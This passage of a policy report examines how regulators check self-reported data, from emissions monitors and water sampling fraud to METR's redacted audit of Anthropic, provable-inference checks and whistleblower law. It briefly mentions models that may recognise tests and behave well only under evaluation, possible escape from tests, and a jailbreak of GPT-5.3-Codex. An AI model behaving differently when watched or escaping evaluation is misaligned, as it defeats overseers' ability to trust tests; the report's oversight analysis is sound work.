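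Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the work by dropping one of METR's planned checks partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The reason for dropping it may have been harmless, but a company can't credibly cite an outside audit of its priorities if it can cancel the part that measures them.

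Another disclosure concerned a METR employee who had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. Such conflicts are likely to recur while auditors and developers recruit from the same small pool, and rules against owning shares in a client, like those in Illinois, would not address them.

### Anthropic's reasons and Parliament's request

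Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the same reason and called the details commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument has some merit on safety grounds, because publishing a method for faster AI research could intensify the race that METR was worried about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given cut.

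On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. He gave the company a week to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but she gave a single reason for all the redactions, the same one Anthropic had given before. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

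Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity could justify keeping the material from the public but did not prevent a parliamentary committee from seeing it in confidence. This answers most of White's stated objection, since rivals would learn nothing unless the committee leaked the material. The risk of a leak is not trivial and grows with each additional reader. But Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the material, so it evidently believed that some outsiders could keep it secret.

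Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment. He urged the US Congress to demand the full report and subpoena the company. A legislature would probably need its own experts to interpret the evidence. If those experts independently reached their own estimate before comparing it with METR's, they would be checking METR's work roughly as the engineering colleges checked the work of Gujarat's auditors.

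## Measurements that the company does not control

Even an independent auditor mostly examines evidence that the company produced. A regulator can reduce its reliance on company evidence by using automatic instruments, choosing records to check at random, or doing the testing itself. Companies and local officials have found ways around several of these methods, but some of the methods have made reports much more accurate.

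### Monitors that make gaps expensive

The US Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. A plant needs one allowance for each ton it emits, and plants can buy and sell allowances, so a plant that underreported its emissions by 1,000 tons would save the price of 1,000 allowances. To prevent this, most plants that burn fossil fuels must run continuous emission monitors, which measure the gas in the chimney. According to the EPA (2021), plants submit the hourly readings every quarter, and the agency publishes them.

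The plants install and maintain these monitors, so a manager could still switch one off when emissions are high. The program's rules on missing data discourage this. If gaps are short and rare, the plant fills each one with the average of the valid hours before and after it. As gaps become longer or more frequent, the formulas become more likely to overstate emissions. Eventually the plant may have to report the highest concentration or gas flow it could produce, regardless of what it actually produced. A missed or failed quality test also makes readings invalid, so neglecting the monitor costs money too.

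Suppose a plant emits one ton an hour, could emit at most three, and has no working monitor for 100 hours. If it has to report the maximum for those hours, it needs 300 allowances instead of the 100 that would cover its actual emissions. By contrast, England's rule for sewage samples counted a missing sample as a pass, so Southern Water gained by having nothing to measure.

From 2015 to 2019, American plants had valid measurements for 99.4% of the hours they reported, counting each type of measurement separately. They were missing 0.9% of the data for sulphur dioxide and 1.1% for gas flow. Plants filled about 42% of the missing hours with values from the group of formulas most likely to overstate emissions. These figures cover every emissions programme that uses the same monitoring rules. EPA had no comparison group of plants without the rules, so the figures can't show how much of the good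 record is due to the penalty for gaps. The rules also leave a small loophole, because a plant that loses the data for a single high-emission hour between two low-emission hours will report less than it emitted. It can't do this often before the harsher formulas apply.

A regulator could treat missing AI test results the same way and count each one as a success for the model. OpenAI left six of 40 challenges out of one hacking test. Under such a rule, a developer whose model was close to a threshold would have good reason to get every challenge working. A sliding scale like the American one would avoid punishing a developer heavily for an occasional software crash.

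### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution, and many reported suspiciously many days just inside the limit. After the central government declared a "war on pollution" in 2013, nearly all cities got automatic monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution that cities reported immediately before and after they switched to automatic monitoring. Cities switched on different days, so a change in the weather or the economy can't easily explain a jump that coincided with the switch.

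Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the earlier figures had led people to protect themselves too little. Some of the jump could have come from better instruments rather than an end to falsification, but in either case the figures given to the public had been far too low.

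Local officials then began to interfere with the air that reached the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how some sprayed water near the stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low to be believed.

Officials could also improve readings without falsifying them, by cleaning only the air around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to show that after the monitors were automated, pollution near them fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. The effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant, according to a summary of the study in HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). Any test whose contents are known in advance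 has this weakness. If a government always tested AI models with the same questions, developers could train their models on those questions without addressing similar dangers that the questions don't cover.

### Monitors with other business to win

In 2016 China's central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It chose the firms by tender, paid them itself and gave each one a scattered set of cities, so that no firm would become close to local officials. This closely resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned and paid centrally, but it had no back-checks.

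The cities couldn't pay their monitors directly, so they gave them other work. Fisman and colleagues found that after the reform, a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to have awarded a procurement contract to the firm that ran its stations, up from a starting rate of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Around the time of these contracts, the stations' pollution readings fell but satellite readings did not. Cities also took fewer actions against air polluters within 15 km of a station than against those 30 to 45 km away.

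By a rough estimate, this undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that awarded such contracts. The evidence for collusion is circumstantial, because satellites measure ground-level pollution less precisely than stations do and cities chose when to award contracts. But it is hard to find an innocent reason why station readings would improve after a contract was awarded if the air did not.

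The experience weakens the case for relying on central payment alone. An AI evaluator could receive its whole fee from the government and still hope for consulting work from the developers it tests. A ban on such work would remove that incentive, but Fisman and colleagues suspect that China avoided one because it might have discouraged firms from bidding. AI has even fewer qualified evaluators.

### Power plants that satellites did not confirm

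China also required large polluters to install continuous monitors in their chimneys and to upload the readings to public websites. In July 2014 the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", which were more polluted and densely populated.

*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) checked whether satellite measurements matched the sulphur dioxide data that plants reported. A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, so the study used 35 relatively isolated plants, each of which accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 km.

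| | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 | −51% | Close to zero |
| Other regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |

The satellites should show a smaller fall in sulphur dioxide than the plants report, because they also measure sulphur dioxide from other sources. The results outside the key regions are therefore consistent with mostly honest reporting. In the key regions, the plants reported that their sulphur dioxide had halved, but the satellites detected almost no change.

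The mismatch doesn't prove that the plants in key regions falsified their data. The 35 plants were split between the two groups, so each estimate depends on only a few. Many plants in key regions also reported breaking the new limit. The share of hourly readings within the limit fell from about 100% to about 50% when the limit tightened, and a plant that was freely inventing its data would have reported better compliance. But the mismatch appeared where the standard was hardest to meet, as the gap between monitored and unmonitored days did in American counties. Regulators with limited resources should probably check automatic readings most closely where the limits are strictest.

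The satellite was useful because it measured the same pollution without the plant's cooperation. AI regulators have a partial equivalent for released models, which anyone with access can retest, but none for models that a developer uses only internally.

### How many records to check

An inspector who can't check every record can choose some at random. If a share $f$ of a company's records is false and the inspector checks $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

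$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a fraction $f$ of records is false, the chance that $n$ random checks all land on true records is $(1-f)^n$. With 5% of records false, 60 random checks find at least one false record about 95% of the time.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
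| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sixty checks are about as informative for a company with 10,000 records as for one with a million, so random inspection of large companies takes relatively little work. It works best against routine falsification, and will probably miss a single serious incident that a company hides among thousands of ordinary records.

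The formula also works only if an inspector can recognise a false record. Southern Water later judged that 29% of its 584 no-flow events were probably or very probably artificial. An inspector who picked ten of those events at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one artificial event. But the paperwork looked normal, and the proof was in emails and tanker movements. If the inspector could recognise only one in five artificial events, the chance of catching any would fall to about 45%. Asking for the tanker records for those ten days would have been more useful than reading the forms for another hundred events.

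An AI evaluation can involve thousands of runs, each with a log of what the model did. A regulator could draw 60 logs at random and check whether the developer had graded them correctly, which would be quick and would not require rerunning anything. It would be safer to draw the sample from records of computer use than from a list supplied by the developer, because the developer could leave bad runs off the list. Records of computer use should show every run, including those that the developer discarded. The regulator could also take a separate sample of the discarded runs, where selective reporting is most likely to show.

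### England's plan to end self-monitoring

England is the clearest case of a government deciding to stop relying on companies' own measurements. Water companies had taken the official samples at their treatment works since 2009. In March 2023 the environment department, Defra, still defended the arrangement in *Coverage of Operator Self Monitoring*, pointing out that regulators made unannounced inspections, assessed companies' data and were investigating possible illegal spills at thousands of works.

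By January 2024 the government of the day had promised to end self-monitoring. Responding for the Rivers Trust, a conservation charity, Woodard (2024) called the practice "a spectacular failure" in *Press Statement*, but warned that the Environment Agency lacked the money to replace it after a decade of cuts. Without new funding, he wrote, England might move "from self-policing to non-policing". This is a serious objection to taking measurement away from companies in any industry, because a regulator that can't afford enough samples of its own may learn less than it did from the companies' biased ones.

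The next government renewed the promise after Sir Jon Cunliffe's review of the water industry. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, it said it would pass oversight to a new single regulator and move to "Open Monitoring". The plan for the single regulator appeared in Defra's January 2026 white paper, *A New Vision for Water*. The companies' own trade body, Water UK, wants self-monitoring scrapped because the public has no faith in it, according to its *Monitoring and Operator Self Monitoring*.

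Progress since then has been slow. In March 2026 Emma Hardy, a junior environment minister, told Parliament that the Environment Agency had supplied only initial information on the cost (Hardy (2026), in *Water Companies*). When an MP asked that month whether the government had set an end date, Hardy replied on 13 April by repeating the commitment and describing a system with more digital and automatic monitoring (Hardy (2026), in *Water*). On 19 May, in another answer titled *Water Companies*, she still described the change as a plan: "We will implement an Open Monitoring approach". The move to a single regulator had still not happened in August, according to the Environment Agency's *Why water regulation is changing and how Clear Waters is helping* (2026).

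For now, the main change is more inspection. Water UK reports that Environment Agency inspections more than doubled in 2025. Hardy expected the increase, which includes unannounced visits, to allow deeper audits and reduce reliance on companies' data.

It is less clear who will own and maintain the instruments under Open Monitoring. The ministers' descriptions emphasise automatic equipment and public access to the data. If the companies still run the equipment, the new system will resemble the American power plant monitors, and its success will depend on what happens when a sensor fails. The alarm at Margate failed during one of Southern Water's largest spills. If the public website showed only a blank for such an hour, companies would have little reason to keep their sensors working in a storm. The rule that sampling dates stay secret also needs enforcement. Water UK lists "no notice" of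 sampling among the existing safeguards, but Southern Water's staff broke that safeguard.

### What governments can demand from AI developers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the strongest formal powers to check AI developers' claims. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a provider merely for refusing to answer a request for information. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

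The Commission's AI Office used its powers for the first time on 24 August, when it sent model providers a formal "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed what the office expected providers to have done by then, such as checking whether their models pose systemic risk and preparing the necessary documents. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in these matters, so he saw the process from the companies' side. He found the office "very cooperative" before August and more demanding afterwards.

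An answer to such a request is still self-reported, although the threat of a fine makes omissions riskier. The office can ask every provider the same question, which makes the answers easier to compare than system cards. It can also test models, which would provide more independent evidence, and the appointment of a lead scientific adviser to support testing suggests that it intends to do so. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, and information from any of these might help it decide what to investigate.

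Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has more testing experience but works by agreement with developers. Its tests have found important weaknesses, such as GPT-5.3-Codex giving forbidden help with hacking in response to a particular message. But a developer that gives access voluntarily can decide which version the testers see, how long they have and whether to invite them back.

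The United States chose a voluntary framework as well, in an executive order of June 2026, EO 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it is supposed to work:

1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the classified threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
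3. The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Secret questions are harder for a developer to train on, which avoids the problem seen in China, where officials cleaned the air around known monitors. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, without any outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models. These centres take no money from AI developers, and their staff can handle classified material. But they depend on the agencies that fund them, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from the government.

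The framework has also been less voluntary than the order implies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The power to stop a release gives the government more leverage to obtain accurate data than it would have if it could only ask. But the criteria are unknown, so developers can't easily prepare for a test and the public can't judge whether a decision was about safety. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

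Government testers with full access can still get a misleading result, because a model may recognise their tests as easily as the developer's. They also have to trust that the model they tested is the one the public later uses.

### Proving which model answered

Outside testers usually send questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers. The developer could give them a safer version than the one it sells, or change the model a month later and keep its name. Testers might not be able to tell from the answers. They can compare writing style or typical mistakes, but this is unreliable when the two versions are very similar.

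Cryptography offers a stronger check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that it built with researchers at universities and a cryptography company. "Inference" means running a trained model to get an answer. A regulator could use such a system in three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a small file calculated from the model's weights. It can't later swap in different weights that match the same commitment, and the file doesn't reveal the weights.
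2. Testers send their questions and get a mathematical proof with each answer. They check that the proof matches the commitment.
3. After release, the regulator sends questions as an ordinary customer, asks for proofs and checks them against the same commitment.

If the proofs in steps 2 and 3 pass, the same weights produced both sets of answers. The regulator can confirm this without trusting the developer or seeing the weights.

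The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The commitment took 39 minutes to prepare and covered roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), the proof was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in around 20 seconds.

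No developer would pay 72 times as much for every answer, but a regulator needs proofs for only a few. If a developer secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, proofs of 60 randomly chosen answers would reveal this about 95% of the time. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the cost of running the model. The developer would have to record its answers before learning which ones the regulator had selected, because otherwise it could send just those questions to the approved model.

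*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that requires less computation. It replaces the full proof with checks on samples and relies on statistical properties of neural networks. The assurance is weaker, but it might be enough for a regulator that mainly wants to catch a developer substituting a different model.

FlashProve's security also depends on its software being correct. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's properties. It also wrote two verifiers, one in Lean and a faster one for everyday use, which agreed on every test proof. But the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The code is public, so outsiders can do this without Anthropic's permission.

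Even a perfect proof of a model's identity covers only its weights. OpenAI tested the filter for GPT-5.3-Codex with earlier models, and a proof of the new model's identity would not have shown whether the filter worked as well with it. A developer can also change the hidden instructions or tools around a model without changing its weights. Proof of identity also does not make a test more realistic, since the same weights can behave well in an evaluation and badly elsewhere.

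These checks don't cover models that a developer never declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a group of AI computers is doing, without the developer being able to tamper with it. This could help a regulator check the work that a developer has declared, including the use of internal models, but the paper explicitly leaves out undeclared computers. To find those, a regulator would need other evidence, such as chip purchases, electricity use, or a tip from someone who works for the developer.

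## Whistleblowers and how misreporting comes to light

Tips exposed the misreporting at Edison and Chubu after their regulators had accepted the false figures. At PG&E and Southern Water, another government agency warned of the problem. Some employees at each company knew before the regulator did, so how long misreporting lasts depends partly on whether employees feel able to report it.

### How the four utility cases came to light

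In March 2003, when Edison's survey scores had been unreliable for about six years, a senior vice president received the first anonymous letter, which the company's auditors dismissed. The second, in November, alleged that managers had encouraged the falsification and that executives knew, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking* (2008). This time the writer also sent copies to state regulators and other officials, the Los Angeles Times reported, so Edison could no longer treat the matter as internal. It reported the matter to the commission in March 2004.

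The 2003 letters concerned the survey, but they led Edison to check its other metrics and discover that it had undercounted injuries. Robert Barnett, the judge who first heard the case, wrote that without a whistleblower the fraud "might be continuing today", according to the Los Angeles Times. Nobody can prove this, but it is believable because the first internal review failed.

The regulator's own experts examined Chubu's false earthquake data and accepted the result. In September 2023, the Nuclear Regulation Authority approved the company's estimate of the strongest likely shaking, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. In February 2025, someone reported the data selection through a whistleblower channel provided by Japan's nuclear law. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026),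 the authority normally publishes its dealings with power companies but kept this case quiet to protect the source while it questioned Chubu from May onward. The company confirmed the misconduct in December.

PG&E's internal auditors found part of the problem long before the regulator heard of it. *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Allen* (2020) describes a 2010 audit that found a software fault that let employees stop the clock on a job just by opening its record, so the reported 99% on-time rate for that year was unreliable. A second audit in 2012 found the same fault, which PG&E then only partly fixed. The company had also found falsified records by 2009, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Investigative Report into the Operations and Practices of Pacific Gas & Electric* (2018).

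The state regulator learned of the possible falsification in April 2016, from the federal pipeline safety agency. Allen's decision doesn't explain how that agency found out, so it's unclear whether an employee tipped it off. The next month, quality staff told PG&E's senior leaders about unreported late jobs. One vice president asked another to investigate, who never reported back. The leaders didn't learn that the problem had persisted until March 2017, when reviewers from a gas industry association visited and talked to employees. The reviewers told them that the true performance "was being shielded, and employees knew it". Consultants later estimated that as many as 170,135 jobs had been late since 2012, compared with the 34,998 that PG&E had recorded, though some of the errors were honest.

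Ofwat mentions no whistleblower in its account of Southern Water. The Environment Agency told Ofwat in December 2016 that it was investigating the company's data, and in June 2017 Ofwat issued a legal demand for documents. Giving an unreliable or incomplete answer to such a demand can be a criminal offence. The company came across the manipulated samples in November 2017 while retrieving old emails to comply, and it told Ofwat in March 2018. Its lawyers eventually searched about 3 million emails and attachments for phrases such as "no flow" and "next sample".

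| Company | What exposed the misreporting | What had missed it or failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Edison | Anonymous letters, 2003 | Six years of reward claims and an internal audit |
| PG&E | Federal agency's warning, 2016 | Internal audits in 2010 and 2012 |
| Southern Water | Regulators' investigations, 2016–17 | About seven years of sample returns |
| Chubu | Tip to the regulator, 2025 | The regulator's technical review, 2023 |

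### Who usually detects corporate fraud

Four cases are too few to show which method of detection works best. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known systematic study, traced who brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for only 7%.

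These shares understate what auditors do, because an auditor who makes a company correct its accounts before publication prevents a fraud that would otherwise have entered the sample. But the shares suggest that a regulator should not rely on any one group, including the official inspectors.

The same three economists later estimated how much fraud nobody detects, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors and exposed them to unusual scrutiny. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, then

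$$\text{normal detection rate} \approx \frac{\text{share of other companies caught}}{\text{share of Andersen's clients caught}}$$

Suppose scrutiny exposed fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients, while fraud came to light at only 3% of other companies. The normal detection rate would then be about one third. The study found roughly that rate, which means two frauds stay hidden for each one exposed. The true detection rate could be even lower, since intense scrutiny also misses some frauds. The estimate covers financial fraud at listed companies, and nobody has made a similar one for safety data.

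### Whether rewards produce better tips

The United States pays some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that cheated the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when they exceed $1 million.

Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and False Claims Act rewards are common, but 14% in industries where such rewards were unavailable. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care also produces detailed billing records, which make fraud easier for an employee to prove.

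Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that made False Claims Act rewards more attractive in some parts of the United States than in others. Where the incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if the money had attracted mainly weak claims.

Weak claims still take up regulators' time. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people submitted more than 14,000 of them. An agency with a handful of AI specialists could not read that many, although it could reject repeat filers fairly easily.

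Critics also worry that rewards discourage employees from telling their own company first. An employee paid a percentage of the penalty might wait for the fraud to grow. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and it treats internal reporting as a reason to pay more. It has said that most insiders who won awards had first raised the problem at work, which is reassuring but leaves out people whose tips earned nothing. Edison's first letter went to the company, whose auditors dismissed it, which shows why immediate outside reporting can be useful.

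### Protections for AI staff

None of the new AI laws pays whistleblowers. They protect employees from retaliation, and they differ mainly in who qualifies.

| | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
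| New York (general labour law) | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers or public bodies, usually after telling the employer |
| Illinois (from 2027) | The same group as in California | The same two subjects as in California | Channels include the Attorney General's hotline and an anonymous internal process |
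| European Union | Workers, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office |

New York protects whistleblowers mainly through its general labour law rather than the RAISE Act. In Europe, the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous tips in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Anyone can use the tool, but European law may do little to stop an American employer from firing an engineer in San Francisco who uses it.

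California and Illinois also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Illinois, the company must update the employee who made the report every month and brief its officers and directors every quarter, except any who are implicated, according to Morrison Foerster. A channel like this might have got what the PG&E employees knew past the vice president who never reported back. California lets employees sue and recover their legal fees if they win, but Illinois's act gives individuals no right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation there may have to rely on the Attorney General or another law.

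California's whistleblower protections are narrower than critics wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments that restricted eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An early draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the enacted text covers neither. It also leaves out employees whose jobs do not involve safety risks, such as an engineer who notices that colleagues deleted test logs.

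SB 53 also protects warnings about lawful conduct only if they concern a catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might escape from a test and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. A version of Grassley's proposal attached to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors.

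The law's author, Scott Wiener, and its sponsors presented it as a way to let staff at AI developers warn of serious dangers. Their argument has some merit because many AI risks break no law. California already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of law to the government, and SB 53 extends protection to reports of some risks that are legal. Because of the older rule, the amendments' narrow definition of a covered employee matters less for misreporting than for warnings about dangerous but legal conduct. Publishing a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53, so the older rule would probably protect the engineer who noticed the deleted logs and reported it.

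### What staff can see that an auditor cannot

An auditor examines what a company has kept and agreed to show. Chubu's reviewers never saw the rejected simulations, and someone auditing an AI developer may never see discarded test runs. An engineer who ran an evaluation ten times knows that the company published only the best result, even if the auditor receives a complete and accurate log of that run.

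Staff also hear the reasons for decisions, while company records might show only what was done. They may know that a manager called a run invalid only after seeing its score, or that a team chose an easier version of a test because the first one had put the model over a threshold. The reviewers at PG&E learned about concealed delays by talking to employees, and an AI auditor could similarly interview junior staff without their managers present.

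Those employees have a financial reason to stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it covers, but it does not compensate employees whose shares lose value when a report damages the company.

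A reward could offset some of this, but a share of the penalty would be too small. Illinois's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so even 30% of that would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. An effective reward scheme would need larger penalties or a separate fund. Employees may sometimes do better under existing law, because the SEC can pay for information about companies that mislead their investors.

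Employees may also fear dismissal after OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Another, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

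The public evidence can't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the breach in detail, and Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the article on federal law, is not a neutral observer. Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not have helped them, because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. That is a serious gap in a system that increasingly depends on such evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who deal with METR now have cause to say less, as the three researchers warned in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

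Small teams also make anonymity harder. Edison employed about 200 planners in 2002, according to the CPUC, so an anonymous letter could have come from any of them. If only six people at an AI developer knew about a discarded test, its managers could probably guess who had reported it. A regulator could protect the source by asking every developer the same question about discarded tests, so that the company involved could not tell whether anyone had reported it.

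## Penalties and when misreporting pays

Tips, independent measurements and random checks all make a regulator more likely to catch a false report. Whether they deter a company also depends on what it loses when caught. Southern Water and Edison both paid large sums, but most of the money was what they had gained by misreporting, and the additional penalty was much smaller.

### The basic condition

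Suppose a company gains $b$ by misreporting. With probability $p$ the regulator catches it, and the company then has to repay $b$ and pay a further penalty $F$. Otherwise it keeps the money. Its expected profit is

$$(1-p)\,b - pF = b - p\,(b+F)$$

so misreporting pays when

$$b > p\,(b+F), \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+F}$$

A clawback makes a company repay the money it gained or saved through false reports. A clawback alone never deters a company that thinks it might escape detection, because the company ends up where an honest one would have been if it is caught, and ahead if it is not. Deterrence therefore requires a further penalty, $F$, of at least $b(1-p)/p$. The last column below applies this formula to a gain of £91.2 million, roughly what Southern Water made.

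| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed on top of repayment | For a gain of £91.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain | £821 million |
| 25% | 3 times the gain | £274 million |
| One in three | Twice the gain | £182 million |
| 50% | Equal to the gain | £91 million |
| 75% | A third of the gain | £30 million |

### Southern Water's odds

The £91.2 million comes from Ofwat's *Final decision to impose a financial penalty on Southern Water Services Limited* (2019). It consists of the £75 million in penalties that the company had avoided by manipulating its sewage samples, plus an allowance for the delay in paying them. Ofwat thought a fine of £37.7 million was appropriate on top. It cut this to £3 million because the company agreed to give customers a further £31.7 million in rebates and to repay the avoided penalties faster than usual, which Ofwat valued at £3 million. Leaving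 out that notional value, $F$ was £34.7 million, and the break-even point was

$$\frac{91.2}{91.2+34.7} \approx 0.72$$

Southern Water would have expected to lose money by misreporting only if it put its chance of being caught above about 72%. If the true chance was one in three, the rate Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated for corporate fraud, the company's expected net gain was about £49 million.

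This was the highest penalty Ofwat had ever imposed relative to a company's size, and the law would not have allowed a much larger one. A fine can't exceed 10% of the relevant turnover, a limit of £58.8 million on the latest figures. Even a fine at that limit would have lowered the break-even point only to 61%. Ofwat considered factors including the seriousness of the conduct, the company's gains, deterrence and earlier cases, but not the likelihood of detection. Without some estimate of that likelihood, a regulator can't tell whether a fine is large enough to deter.

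The 72% depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- The company cares only about its average profit. A cautious company would stop at a lower risk of being caught.
- The regulator finds and recovers the whole gain. If Ofwat had found only half of it, even certain detection would have left the company slightly ahead.
- $p$ covers the whole scheme, including the chance that the regulator can prove what it suspects.
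- The company loses nothing else. In 2021 a court fined Southern Water £90 million for illegal sewage discharges, a different offence. If managers had expected the sampling fraud to expose those discharges too, the break-even point would have been about 42%.
- The people who decide to misreport are weighing the company's money and not their own bonuses or jobs.

Southern Water also had to pay for investigations and repairs, but Ofwat gave these costs little weight as a deterrent. The prospect of paying them had not stopped the company, and it should have been spending money on its treatment works anyway.

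### Edison's $146 million

The $146 million that Edison lost over its customer surveys and injury records breaks down in a similar way, according to the CPUC:

| | Refunded | Claims given up |
|---|---|---|
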